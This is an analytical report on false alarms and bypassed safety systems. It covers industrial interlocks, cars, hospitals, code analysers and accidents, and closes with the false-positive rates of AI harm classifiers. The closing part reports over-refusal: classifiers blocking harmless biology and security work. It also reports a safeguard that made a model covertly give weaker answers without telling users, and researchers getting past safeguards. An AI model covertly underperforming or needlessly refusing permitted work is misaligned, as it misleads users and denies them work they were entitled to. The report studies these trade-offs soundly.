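ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, calls for designers to address the motive for defeating an interlock as well as the means. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a chapter on minimising the motivation to defeat interlocks and an annex on assessing it. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a manufacturer's guide to the previous edition, describes four steps. Designers start with the basic requirements for the interlock and its installation. They then check whether anyone would still have a reason to defeat it, remove or reduce that reason if they can, and make the interlock harder to defeat if some motive remains.

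To find the motive for switching off a safeguard, a designer can list every task the machine's users will do, from normal production to clearing a jam, and ask whether each is possible with the safeguard working and whether it would be faster, easier or easier to see without it. If a worker has to watch the tool during setup, the machine might get a mode that runs slowly and only while the worker holds down a button.

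The EU's new Machinery Regulation has similar requirements. *Defeating of safeguards*, a 2025 article by the consultancy IBF Solutions, quotes its rules that safeguards must not be easy to bypass, must obstruct the view of the work as little as possible, and must allow essential maintenance, if possible without being removed or disabled. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, machines should also need little operator intervention, and any unavoidable intervention must be easy and safe. IBF Solutions says that manufacturers who learn that users regularly bypass a safeguard must analyse the causes and, if necessary, act on them.

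This puts more of the responsibility on manufacturers, who can add an operating mode much more easily than a machine operator can. In the newer German survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards during commissioning or servicing. Hofmann's *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (2022) also attributes most defeating of safeguards to a protective concept that does not suit the way people use the machine.

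These requirements address obstruction more directly than false trips. The standard for process plants requires a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function, but a designer can follow the four steps for an interlock without stating one. When asked what would help most to prevent defeating, 72.4% of respondents to the German survey chose "intelligent" safeguards, which include cameras that can tell a person from a machine. These safeguards could reduce false stops, but the tests of such cameras showed that reducing false stops can also mean missing more people.

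### Driver assistance left on or off

Cars provide better usage records than workshops, because a researcher can check the settings instead of asking the owner. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025) checked more than 2,000 vehicles from six manufacturers at dealerships around Washington, DC, for *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. They included only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car.

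| System | Share of equipped vehicles with it on | Range between manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 93% | 86–100% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 87% | 56–99% |
| Visual speed warning | 70% | – |
| Audible speed warning | 14% | – |

The two speed warnings show that false positives are only one reason for leaving a system off. Drivers were five times as likely to have the visual warning on as the audible one, although both respond to speeding and the audible warning need not be wrong more often. A sound is harder to ignore, and passengers hear it too. Some of the difference could also come from the manufacturer's default, since a driver who never opened the menu would leave the audible warning off if the car came that way.

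Drivers used to leave lane systems on much less often. In an earlier study of 983 vehicles, IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* reported that 51% had theirs on, compared with 90% or more for other crash-avoidance systems. Ian Reagan, the study's lead author, explained that lane alerts can go off fairly often in normal driving when there is no imminent danger. Drivers were slightly more likely to leave on warnings that used vibration (54%) than those that used sound (46%).

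IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* says that newer designs are both less annoying and a little harder to turn off, so the increase to 87% doesn't prove that drivers accept a better detector. Cox and colleagues found that systems were on more often when drivers had to turn them off through a settings menu rather than with a button. Systems that steer the car back into its lane were also on more often than those that only warn. The records can't be used to separate these causes, because manufacturers changed several features at once and buyers chose their own cars. A high share of cars with automatic braking on also partly reflects the lack of a switch, because drivers can't disable front crash prevention in many current designs, according to Collision Repair Mag.

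Switching a system off can also distort estimates of how well it works. IIHS reported that lane departure warning reduced relevant crashes by 11%, less than earlier studies had found, and suggested that drivers often had it switched off. Nobody knew what share of the time it was on. If it was on half the time and had no effect when off, an 11% reduction overall would mean a reduction of about 22% while it was on.

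Records of false activations by automatic braking are much poorer. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda vehicles after 278 complaints that the system had braked with nothing in the way. That is about 1.6 complaints per 10,000 vehicles over several years. A false-positive rate can't be calculated from these complaints, because most drivers probably never file one and nobody counted the harmless situations in which the cars correctly did not brake. Even a low rate may be unacceptable, because false braking can cause a crash if another car is following closely.

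A US rule adopted in 2024 requires cars with automatic braking to pass tests for false activation. The car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without the system adding more than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking. Passing shows that the system handles two known causes of false braking, but not how often it will brake for a shadow or an overhead sign on an ordinary road.

### Hospital alarms and drug warnings

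*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients in one US hospital produced about 2.56 million alarms in 31 days, of which about 382,000 were audible. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. Two beds would produce about 374 a day, more than the roughly 300 that ISA-18.2 gives as the most a control-room operator can manage. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false.

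*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) reports on 210 hours of filmed patient care, during which there were 5,070 alarms. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward called for no treatment or consultation. The more such alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one.

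This fits the idea that useless alarms reduce compliance. But a busy shift could produce the same pattern, because a restless child sets off more alarms and also takes up more of the nurse's time.

Prescribing software provides a clearer record of what people do, because it logs each warning a doctor overrides. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined about 2 million drug orders. The software gave warnings on 7.9% of them, or about 157,000 times, and doctors overrode 52.6% of the warnings. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate. If the sample was representative, doctors wrongly overrode about a quarter of all warnings.

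The averages conceal large differences between types of warning:

| Type of warning | Share of warnings overridden | Share of those overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

A hospital that looked only at override rates might have concluded that the allergy and kidney warnings were equally useless and turned both off. That would have removed mostly unnecessary allergy warnings, but also kidney warnings that doctors should usually have followed. An override is therefore poor evidence of a false positive unless someone also reviews the patient's record, and even then other reviewers might disagree.

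### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

Frequent false alerts do not always lead professionals to ignore true ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined recordings of 495 alerts that warned US controllers of two aircraft getting too close. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers in centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly.

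Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the traffic on radar, so they could usually judge the situation for themselves, whereas the DuPont operators had no such view of their leak. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study also ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them.

The alerts were also much more reliable than those in many other systems: 55% were correct, and students in the laboratory still responded to most alarms at similar levels of reliability. The study therefore cannot show what controllers would do if 98% of their alerts were false, as in the AI classifier example. It could also have missed rare failures, because even if controllers had responded to all of the roughly 270 true alerts, the real rate at which they ignore such alerts could be as high as 1%.

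The centres differed in ways that could matter, such as how heavy their traffic was and how flight paths usually crossed. Busier centres might have had both more false alerts and more experienced controllers, in which case experience could have hidden an effect of the false alerts on response times.

### Limits set by software engineers

Software companies are among the few organisations that have published a limit for false reports based on how users react. Developers can easily ignore or uninstall static analysers, which check code for likely mistakes without running it, so the companies that supply them have a strong reason to learn how many false reports developers will accept.

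*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes the experience of Coverity, a company that sold a tool that finds bugs in source code. According to the paper, a false-report rate above 30% easily causes problems, because people start to ignore the tool and real bugs get lost among the false ones. Developers who distrust the tool then dismiss complicated real bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed to keep the rate below 20% for its established checks. The first few reports mattered most, since a new user who saw several false ones in a row might dismiss the whole tool.

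*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google required checks that comment on code during review to produce less than 10% "effective" false positives, meaning reports that a developer sees but takes no positive action on. Developers could click "Not useful" on any comment, and Google turned off a check whose rate went above 10% until its authors improved it. By early 2018, developers were clicking "Not useful" about 250 times a day, and reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day. Just under 5% of those clicks were therefore negative, but this figure excludes comments that people ignored.

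Both limits apply to the share of a tool's reports that are false, not to the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless code the tool flags. A 30% limit therefore requires a predictive value of at least 70%. The 70% figure from laboratory studies is a different measure, so the resemblance is a coincidence. Both companies based their limits on years of watching customers and colleagues rather than on experiments, so the limits are good evidence of what their own users accepted and weaker evidence for anyone else.

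Google's limit also depended on how disruptive a mistake would be. The company required effectively no false positives from checks that stop a program from being built. A developer can skip a mistaken comment in seconds but can't continue past a failed build. An AI classifier that blocks an action is more like a failed build, unless the user or the agent can easily get around the block.

Google's definition of an "effective false positive" depends on how the developer reacts to the warning. A correct warning counts as one if its explanation is so bad that the developer ignores it, but a wrong warning doesn't count if the developer changes the code anyway because the new version is easier to read. This definition suits a tool meant to get developers to improve their code, and it gives the people who build the tool a reason to write clear explanations.

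Google's definition of an effective false positive, which includes reports that people ignore, would be dangerous for a safety system. It would cover the DuPont alarm that operators ignored while gas was escaping, and the kidney warnings that doctors wrongly overrode. A manager who relaxed every alarm that staff ignored could remove the ones they most needed to notice. Google's measure is still a useful sign that people are losing interest in a system, provided someone separately checks whether its reports were correct.

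The two measures can differ widely in AI code review. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at ByteDance that uses language models to comment on code. About 75% of its comments were correct, which would meet Coverity's 30% limit on false reports but not its 20% target. Yet for Go, the company's main programming language, developers later changed only 26.7% of the code that the comments flagged. If every unchanged comment counted as an effective false positive, the rate would be about 73%, far above Google's limit. That standard is too harsh, because a developer may agree with a comment but decide that the problem is too small to fix. But developers may also change flagged code for reasons unrelated to the comment.

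The system still had more than 12,000 weekly users, so a rate above 10% did not make people abandon it. It is harder to tell from a user count whether they found it helpful or just worked in teams that had adopted it.

Even when users act on most of a tool's comments, the tool may not save them work. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI reviewer at a company where developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved. The average time to close a proposed code change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced the tool. Developers may have spent the extra time fixing real problems or dealing with trivial ones, and the projects may also have changed in other ways. Turning the reviewer on for a random subset of changes would show how much of the delay it caused.

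## What accident investigations show about ignored and disabled alarms

Surveys and usage records show how often people ignore or switch off a safety system, but rarely what happens when a real hazard follows. Accident investigators use logs, witnesses and damaged equipment to reconstruct what led to the harm. US agencies investigated four accidents in which earlier false or nuisance alarms had affected how people treated a warning.

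| Accident | Deaths | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Korean Air 801, Guam, 1997 | 228 | Aviation staff had restricted the altitude warning to an area far from the airport |
| Metro collision, Washington, 2009 | 9 | The control room received about 8,000 similar alarms a week |
| DuPont gas release, West Virginia, January 2010 | None | Operators took a true alarm for another false one |
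| Deepwater Horizon, Gulf of Mexico, April 2010 | 11 | Gas alarms reached the bridge, but nobody shut down the engines, and other detectors were reportedly set not to sound |

### Alarms that stayed on

The Washington Metro divides its track into about 3,000 electrical sections called track circuits. Equipment sends a signal through the rails of each section to a receiver. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the control system treats a section as occupied when the signal is missing. In *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, traced the crash between the two trains to one faulty circuit. Five days before the crash, workers had replaced a part and raised the transmitter's power. A stray signal then reached the receiver through the equipment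 rack instead of the rails, so the circuit reported an empty track even when a train was on it.

For five days, the circuit failed to detect almost every train. Most continued into the next section, where the system detected them again. On June 22, a slow-moving train stopped with its full length inside the faulty section, and the system sent the train behind it a command to speed up to 55 mph. The operator of the second train applied the emergency brake but had too little time to stop.

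The control room's software could detect this kind of failure. Each week it raised about 3,000 alarms for circuits that seemed to have missed a train and about 5,000 for circuits that showed a train where there was none. Around 100 circuits caused most of the alarms of both types. Many of these circuits were "bobbing", or flicking between vacant and occupied with no train nearby, which set off both types of alarm. Metro therefore classed all these alarms as minor, and the software deleted any that a controller had not acknowledged within 60 seconds. Many were nuisance alarms rather than false ones, because the circuits were faulty but Metro required no specific response.

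Averaged over the week and the control room's three consoles, 8,000 alarms come to about 16 an hour per console. That exceeds 12 an hour, the maximum for one operator in industrial guidance, although two controllers normally shared a console. The NTSB wrote that so many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. It inferred this from the number of alarms and did not measure how the controllers' responses had changed. The NTSB also found it unclear how controllers were supposed to respond to such an alarm.

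Fewer alarms might have led someone to repair the circuit during the five days before the crash, though they probably would not have let the controllers warn either train in the final minute, because the controllers' screens were not designed for that. The crew that installed the new part saw the circuit bobbing, reported it and left. A second crew saw it the next day but did not report it, partly because the circuit had passed a test. Nearly all train operators briefly lost their speed instructions as they crossed the section, but they did not report this either. Such losses were common elsewhere on the network.

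The second crew had simulated a train at only one point on the circuit. A test in the middle of the circuit would have exposed the fault, and Metro had required one since 2005, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about the rule. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the faulty equipment and Metro's failure to adopt this test throughout the system. Only one of its 40 findings mentions the number of alarms, as a reason controllers could not have been expected to foresee the collision.

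The DuPont release is a clearer example of operators disbelieving an alarm, because the CSB blamed that alarm's history and there was no flood of other alarms to explain their decision. If the gas leaked steadily over the five days, about 17 pounds escaped every hour after the alarm. Nobody reported acute effects.

DuPont adopted a new alarm management practice after its own investigation, according to EHS Today's *CSB Investigation on Three Accidents at DuPont Belle, W.Va., Plant*. The company disputed some points in the CSB's report, particularly the relevance of a 1988 memo. A better device alone would not have been enough, because operators who had not heard about the upgrade still judged the new device by the old one's record.

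### Protection that managers agreed to reduce

The minimum safe altitude warning system alerts air traffic controllers when an approaching aircraft is too low, so that they can radio the crew. At Guam, it had been producing nuisance alarms, and the people responsible for it deliberately restricted it. New settings, in use from February 1995, limited it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring covered less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles, and none of it was near the runway.

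FAA's *Boeing 747-300* says that the agency inhibited the warning at Guam because of concerns about its reliability. The change was meant to be temporary. Staff at Guam, the regional office and a technical centre had reportedly agreed to it, but no document recorded the agreement. Evaluators noted in July 1995 that the warning was inhibited, yet the next version of the software, in April 1996, had the same settings. In August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into high ground while approaching Guam in bad weather, killing 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the same source.

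After the crash, FlightGlobal attributed the problem to a software error introduced when the system was modified to reduce false alarms. The NTSB later called it an "intentional inhibition" and listed it as a contributing factor, along with the FAA's failure to manage the system adequately. The NTSB mainly blamed the flight crew, because the captain had not properly briefed and flown the approach and the other two crew members had not effectively monitored him. A working alert could have helped prevent the crash, but a controller would still have had to notice it and warn the crew in time.

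The evidence about Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded after gas and oil surged up its well, is more disputed. The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that some detectors were routinely "inhibited", meaning that they still reported gas or fire to a control panel but did not sound an alarm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), he said managers "from the [offshore installation manager] down" did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. He said he had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion.

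Transocean, the rig's owner, responded with part of an inspection report from that April and statements from crew members who had heard alarms, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. The crew's statements do not contradict Williams, since some detectors could have sounded while others were inhibited.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) explains that the general alarm was manual by design, although news reports gave the impression that the inhibited setting had stopped an automatic one. Detectors sounded alarms in three control locations, and someone there had to decide whether to alert the whole rig. Williams told the inquiry that a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion, according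 to WBUR's *Worker* (2010). But several gas alarms did reach the bridge before the first explosion. The officer on watch could have sounded the general alarm or shut down the engines, a possible ignition source for the gas, but had no training or procedure for deciding when to do so.

Shutting down the engines for a false alarm would have had serious consequences. The engines powered the thrusters that held the rig over the well, and drifting away could have damaged the pipe connecting the rig to the well. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded only that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

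The same report gives a more direct example of false stops leading a crew to bypass a safety system. The control panel for the blowout preventer, a set of valves meant to seal the well, was kept under slight air pressure to keep gas out. If someone left its doors open, the pressure fell and the power cut out automatically, even with no gas nearby. The crew then had to clear and restart the panel, so they left this shutdown permanently bypassed. The chief electrician testified that, according to another crew member, the bypass had been in place for five years and crews on Transocean's other rigs did the same.

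The claim about the fleet is second-hand. The bypass removed a protection against an explosion, but nobody knows whether it contributed to this one, because the Coast Guard could not determine what ignited the gas. The Coast Guard did conclude that Transocean had allowed the crew to inhibit or bypass gas alarms and automatic shutdowns. The evidence that managers approved is more direct here than in the German surveys of machine guards, and it is strongest for Guam.

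None of the four accidents began with one person secretly disabling an alarm. The closest case is the operator of the stopped Metro train, who often broke the rules by driving manually because he did not trust the automatic mode to stop at the right place in stations. This did not switch off the collision protection, which worked the same way in both modes. But the NTSB found that his train stopped entirely within the faulty section because he was driving well below the permitted speed. A train slowing for traffic in automatic mode could also have stopped entirely within that section.

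A lock or a required signature can stop an individual from disabling a system, but it does little when the people who hold the key have already agreed to disable it. At Guam, an expiry date on the temporary settings, like the time limits process plants put on bypasses, would have forced someone to reconsider them. Neither measure would have helped at DuPont or in the Metro control room, where the alarms were still on. Managers there would have needed to track how often staff acted on alarms and whether each alarm was true.

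### Noisy alarms without an accident

Investigators studied these sites because they had accidents. Sites with equally noisy alarms and no accident rarely get a public report, so we can't tell from the four cases how much false alarms increase the risk of an accident. Suppose 900 of 1,000 control rooms have noisy alarms and 100 have quiet ones, and 1% of each group has an accident in a given year. Nine of the ten accidents would happen in noisy control rooms, even though the noise made no difference. To measure the effect of noisy alarms, researchers would have to compare the accident sites with similar sites that had no accident.

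The CSB investigated the DuPont release together with two other accidents at the same plant. Nobody reported acute effects from the release, so even this case might have remained obscure if it had happened alone.

The Metro investigation includes some of the missing comparisons, because the NTSB looked beyond the circuit that failed at Fort Totten, where the fault led to nine deaths within five days. A circuit at another station, Rosslyn, had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988, when the available records begin. It nearly caused two collisions in 2005 but no crash. Tests across the network after the Fort Totten accident found 82 circuits with a similar stray signal in both the transmitter and the receiver, eight of them serious enough to need correction.

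After the Guam crash, the FAA checked 191 altitude-warning systems. Technicians found software errors in two of them (about 1%), at airports in North Carolina and South Carolina, according to FlightGlobal. This count includes software errors of any origin, so it doesn't measure how often staff had restricted a system because of false alarms.

Hindsight is another problem, because investigators already know which alarm was true. At the usual rate, Metro's controllers would have received about 5,700 track-circuit alarms in the five days before the collision. The faulty circuit's alarms stand out to someone working back from the crash, but at the time they looked like the alarms from all the other unreliable circuits. The NTSB allowed for this when it declined to blame the controllers. Hindsight may also lead a technician to remember complaints made before an explosion as more specific than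 they were, and a company has a reason to stress the alarms that worked.

Despite these limits, the cases show that professionals can disregard alarms even when lives are at stake. This answers the objection that the laboratory results reflect only students with nothing but points to lose. The DuPont operators dismissed a true alarm although they were trained staff working with a toxic, flammable gas. At Guam, aviation staff suppressed a warning meant to keep airliners from hitting the ground. One well-documented case is enough to establish the possibility, but not all professionals behave this way, as the air traffic controllers who kept responding to true alerts show.

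Near misses could provide some of the evidence that accident reports leave out, if people recorded them. Nobody had reported the two near-collisions at Rosslyn. A Metro engineer learned of them after overhearing someone mention that train operators had used their emergency brakes in the tunnel. The NTSB recommended that Metro regularly review its recorded train data and let staff report safety problems without fear of punishment. Metro already had the data and software that could find track circuits that were failing to detect trains, but it began running the software twice a day only after the collision.

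## False positives in classifiers that block requests to AI models

An AI company can measure how often its classifiers intervene in ordinary use, whereas accident investigators examine a safety system after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's published rates range from less than 0.05% to 44%, partly because the systems differ and partly because the figures measure different things.

A harm classifier for a chat model is usually a smaller language model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains one. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted subjects. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model then writes example requests and answers for both lists, and the classifier learns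 from these examples to tell permitted content from restricted content. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted list essential for limiting needless refusals.

In this 2025 design, one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer while the model is writing it. The second classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops it as soon as a score crosses the threshold. A long answer therefore has many chances to be stopped by mistake, as does a long session with a coding agent. The successor system averages scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is less likely to end an answer.

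### A cheap screen and a more accurate check

Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute. The 2025 system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that screens all traffic with a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes while it writes, so it adds almost no compute. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier that reads the request and the answer together.

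A false positive from the probe does not interrupt anyone, so Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If the probe had made the decision alone, it would have stopped every exchange it escalated.

With f₁ for the probe's false-positive rate and f₂ for the share of its false positives that the second check confirms, the rate for the whole system is

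f = f₁ × f₂

Detection rates multiply in the same way. If a probe caught 99% of harmful exchanges and the larger classifier caught 95% of those it received, the system would catch about 94%, because the larger classifier does not check exchanges the probe missed. Two-out-of-two voting between pressure sensors similarly reduces false trips but increases misses. A sensitive probe keeps the increase in misses small.

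As with sensors, a second classifier helps less if it makes the same errors as the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers' scores on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get harmful answers. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so adding the probe to a separate classifier corrects more errors than adding a second separate classifier. For escalated exchanges, the system therefore uses a weighted average of the probe's score and a separate classifier's score, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

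The main benefit of the final system was that it used less compute. An earlier version that ran one large classifier on every exchange used about 40 times as much, though it refused slightly fewer production queries (0.038%, compared with 0.050%). Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts and two in the earlier version in about 226,000. Those are too few weaknesses to tell which system is safer.

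### What 0.38% and 0.05% count

The best-known figure from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is a 0.38 percentage point increase in the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues compared refusal rates with and without the classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They reported that the difference, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant.

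The sample was random, so some of the extra refusals could have been correct. But if 1 conversation in 10,000 were a real attempt to get help with chemical weapons, a sample of 5,000 would probably contain one or none, and nearly all the extra refusals would be false positives.

The 0.05% rate from 2026 includes every query the system flagged, rightly or wrongly. It comes from a "shadow deployment", a trial in which a system normally records its decisions without acting on them, so it doesn't show how users would react to the blocks. In its summary of the paper, Anthropic calls this the refusal rate "on harmless queries" and reports an 87% drop from 0.38%. But the 0.38% is an increase per conversation for chemical weapons alone, while the 0.05% is a total per query that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their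 own comparison, it refused 0.073% of production queries, so by that measure refusals fell by about a third.

| Published figure | What it counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | All refusals by an early prototype | Claude.ai traffic |
| 1.74% | Refusals that the paper calls false positives, after improvements | Claude.ai traffic |
| 0.38% | Extra refusals compared with no classifiers | 5,000 conversations |
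| 0.073% | All refusals by the rebuilt 2025 design | Production queries |
| 0.05% | All refusals by the 2026 design | Production queries in one month |
| Under 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered | Claude Fable 5 sessions |

The fall from 44% to 1.74% is the most encouraging result in the table because the improved version also let fewer harmful answers through in Anthropic's tests. Raising the threshold alone would have reduced refusals but let more harmful answers through. Sharma and colleagues also expanded the permitted list and gave the classifiers more varied training examples. To set the thresholds, they first fixed acceptable false-positive rates, such as an increase of at most 0.5% on a public collection of multi-turn conversations, then found the settings that caught the most harmful requests.

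### Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic said at the launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

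The consequences of a false positive depended on the product. In the chat app, the user saw a notice and got a slightly weaker answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Developers using Anthropic's programming interface (API) by default received only a reason for the refusal, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. They could set up a fallback themselves, but until they did, a false positive could break their software.

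Complaints began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic acknowledged that many users found them overly broad.

The angriest complaints were about a safeguard that made Fable 5 deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. The original system card disclosed this, and Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. The company reversed the decision a day after launch, apologised, and made these requests fall back visibly to an Opus model. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

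People notice more false positives when interventions are visible, even if the classifier makes no more mistakes. They can also reword the request, use another model or complain. With a hidden safeguard, an AI researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model is bad at the task or the safeguard weakened the answer. The researcher may start to doubt the model's good answers too, even though the safeguard affects only a small share of traffic.

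On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported getting past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had only got the model to do routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the model returned on July 1. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the company admitted the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

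By Anthropic's account, this miss did little direct harm, but users lost the model for almost three weeks. A company that expects a regulator to react this way has to include the shutdown in the harm from a miss. Under the cost rule, this lowers the threshold for blocking and produces more false stops, even for requests that pose little danger.

Users kept reporting that harmless requests were blocked, and some said their sessions stopped mid-task (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In August, Anthropic released a retrained biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology then usually got through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

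That 85% also gives a rough idea of how imprecise the launch version was. If the new classifier still caught every harmful or dual-use request that the old one did, at least 85% of the old one's biology fallbacks were on content that Anthropic later decided to allow. The new classifier may miss more of those requests, though, because Anthropic says only that it would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research.

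A different wording in September makes the estimate less certain. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower category than all biology-related fallbacks. If the figure applies only to those requests, it can't be used to estimate what share of the original fallbacks were mistaken.

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, brought a similar change to cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic expected users of its coding agent to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from them. Part of the reduction came from a new rule that let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. Such a rule change can reduce interventions even if the classifier applies its rules no more accurately than before.

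According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards blocked much less defensive coding work than Fable 5's but more than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic made them more cautious than Opus 5's because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks. Customers who wanted the strongest model therefore had to accept more wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic kept this approach in November, when it released Fable 5.2 with strong safeguards and let cybersecurity and biomedical organisations apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions.

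### The argument over the safety margin

Anthropic blocks a safety margin of probably harmless requests partly because people who want help with a weapon can present their requests as ordinary research. Another reason is that methods of evading a classifier often get only slightly past its boundary, so they usually let through harmless requests in the margin rather than dangerous ones beyond it.

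The company also argues that the realistic alternative was to release Fable 5 weeks or months later with a more precise classifier. Until then, every user would have had only the weaker models. With the broad classifier, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Even a biologist whose questions all went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than if Anthropic had delayed the release.

Falling back to another model also makes a false positive less harmful. In the cost rule, C_false is then only the difference between a Fable answer and an Opus answer. That difference is small for a simple question, so a low threshold is easier to justify, but it can be much larger for a long task. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on one computer-use benchmark, the model scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened.

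Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, said that the hidden limits made Anthropic look "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own AI research while holding back everyone else, which would increase its power without slowing progress. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, pointed out that the restrictions would also affect people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Making the classifier more accurate would not resolve Howard's objection, which is about whom the rule favours.

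Security specialists said the blocks interfered with routine defensive work. If a company's staff cannot use the model to find a flaw, an attacker may find it first, so some false positives increase the risk of the harm the classifier is meant to prevent. That loss belongs in C_false, but it is hard to measure because nobody can list the flaws defenders would have found.

Anthropic's case is strongest for advanced biology, where a single miss could be catastrophic and where tests it ran or commissioned suggest the model can help experts considerably. It is weaker for tasks that other available models can do, since an attacker can use one of those instead. The need for some margin also doesn't show how wide the margin should be. In June, Fable 5 blocked a request to explain what protein is, which is far from any dangerous subject. Two months of work on the classifier removed most of the biology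 fallbacks. The delay argument justifies a very wide margin for those two months better than it would for two years.

### Who meets the blocks

Even if fewer than 5% of sessions include a fallback on average, the rate can be much higher for some users. For example, if 2% of sessions were about biological research and 90% of these included a fallback, they would add 1.8 percentage points to the average. If the average were 5%, about 3.3% of all other sessions would include a fallback, so a biological research session would be more than 27 times as likely to include one.

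A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US said their team had seen legitimate security prompts trigger the safeguards significantly more often than Anthropic's "roughly 5% false-positive rate" suggested. But Anthropic's figure covers all sessions and includes correct interventions, so the rate for harmless security work could be far higher without contradicting it.

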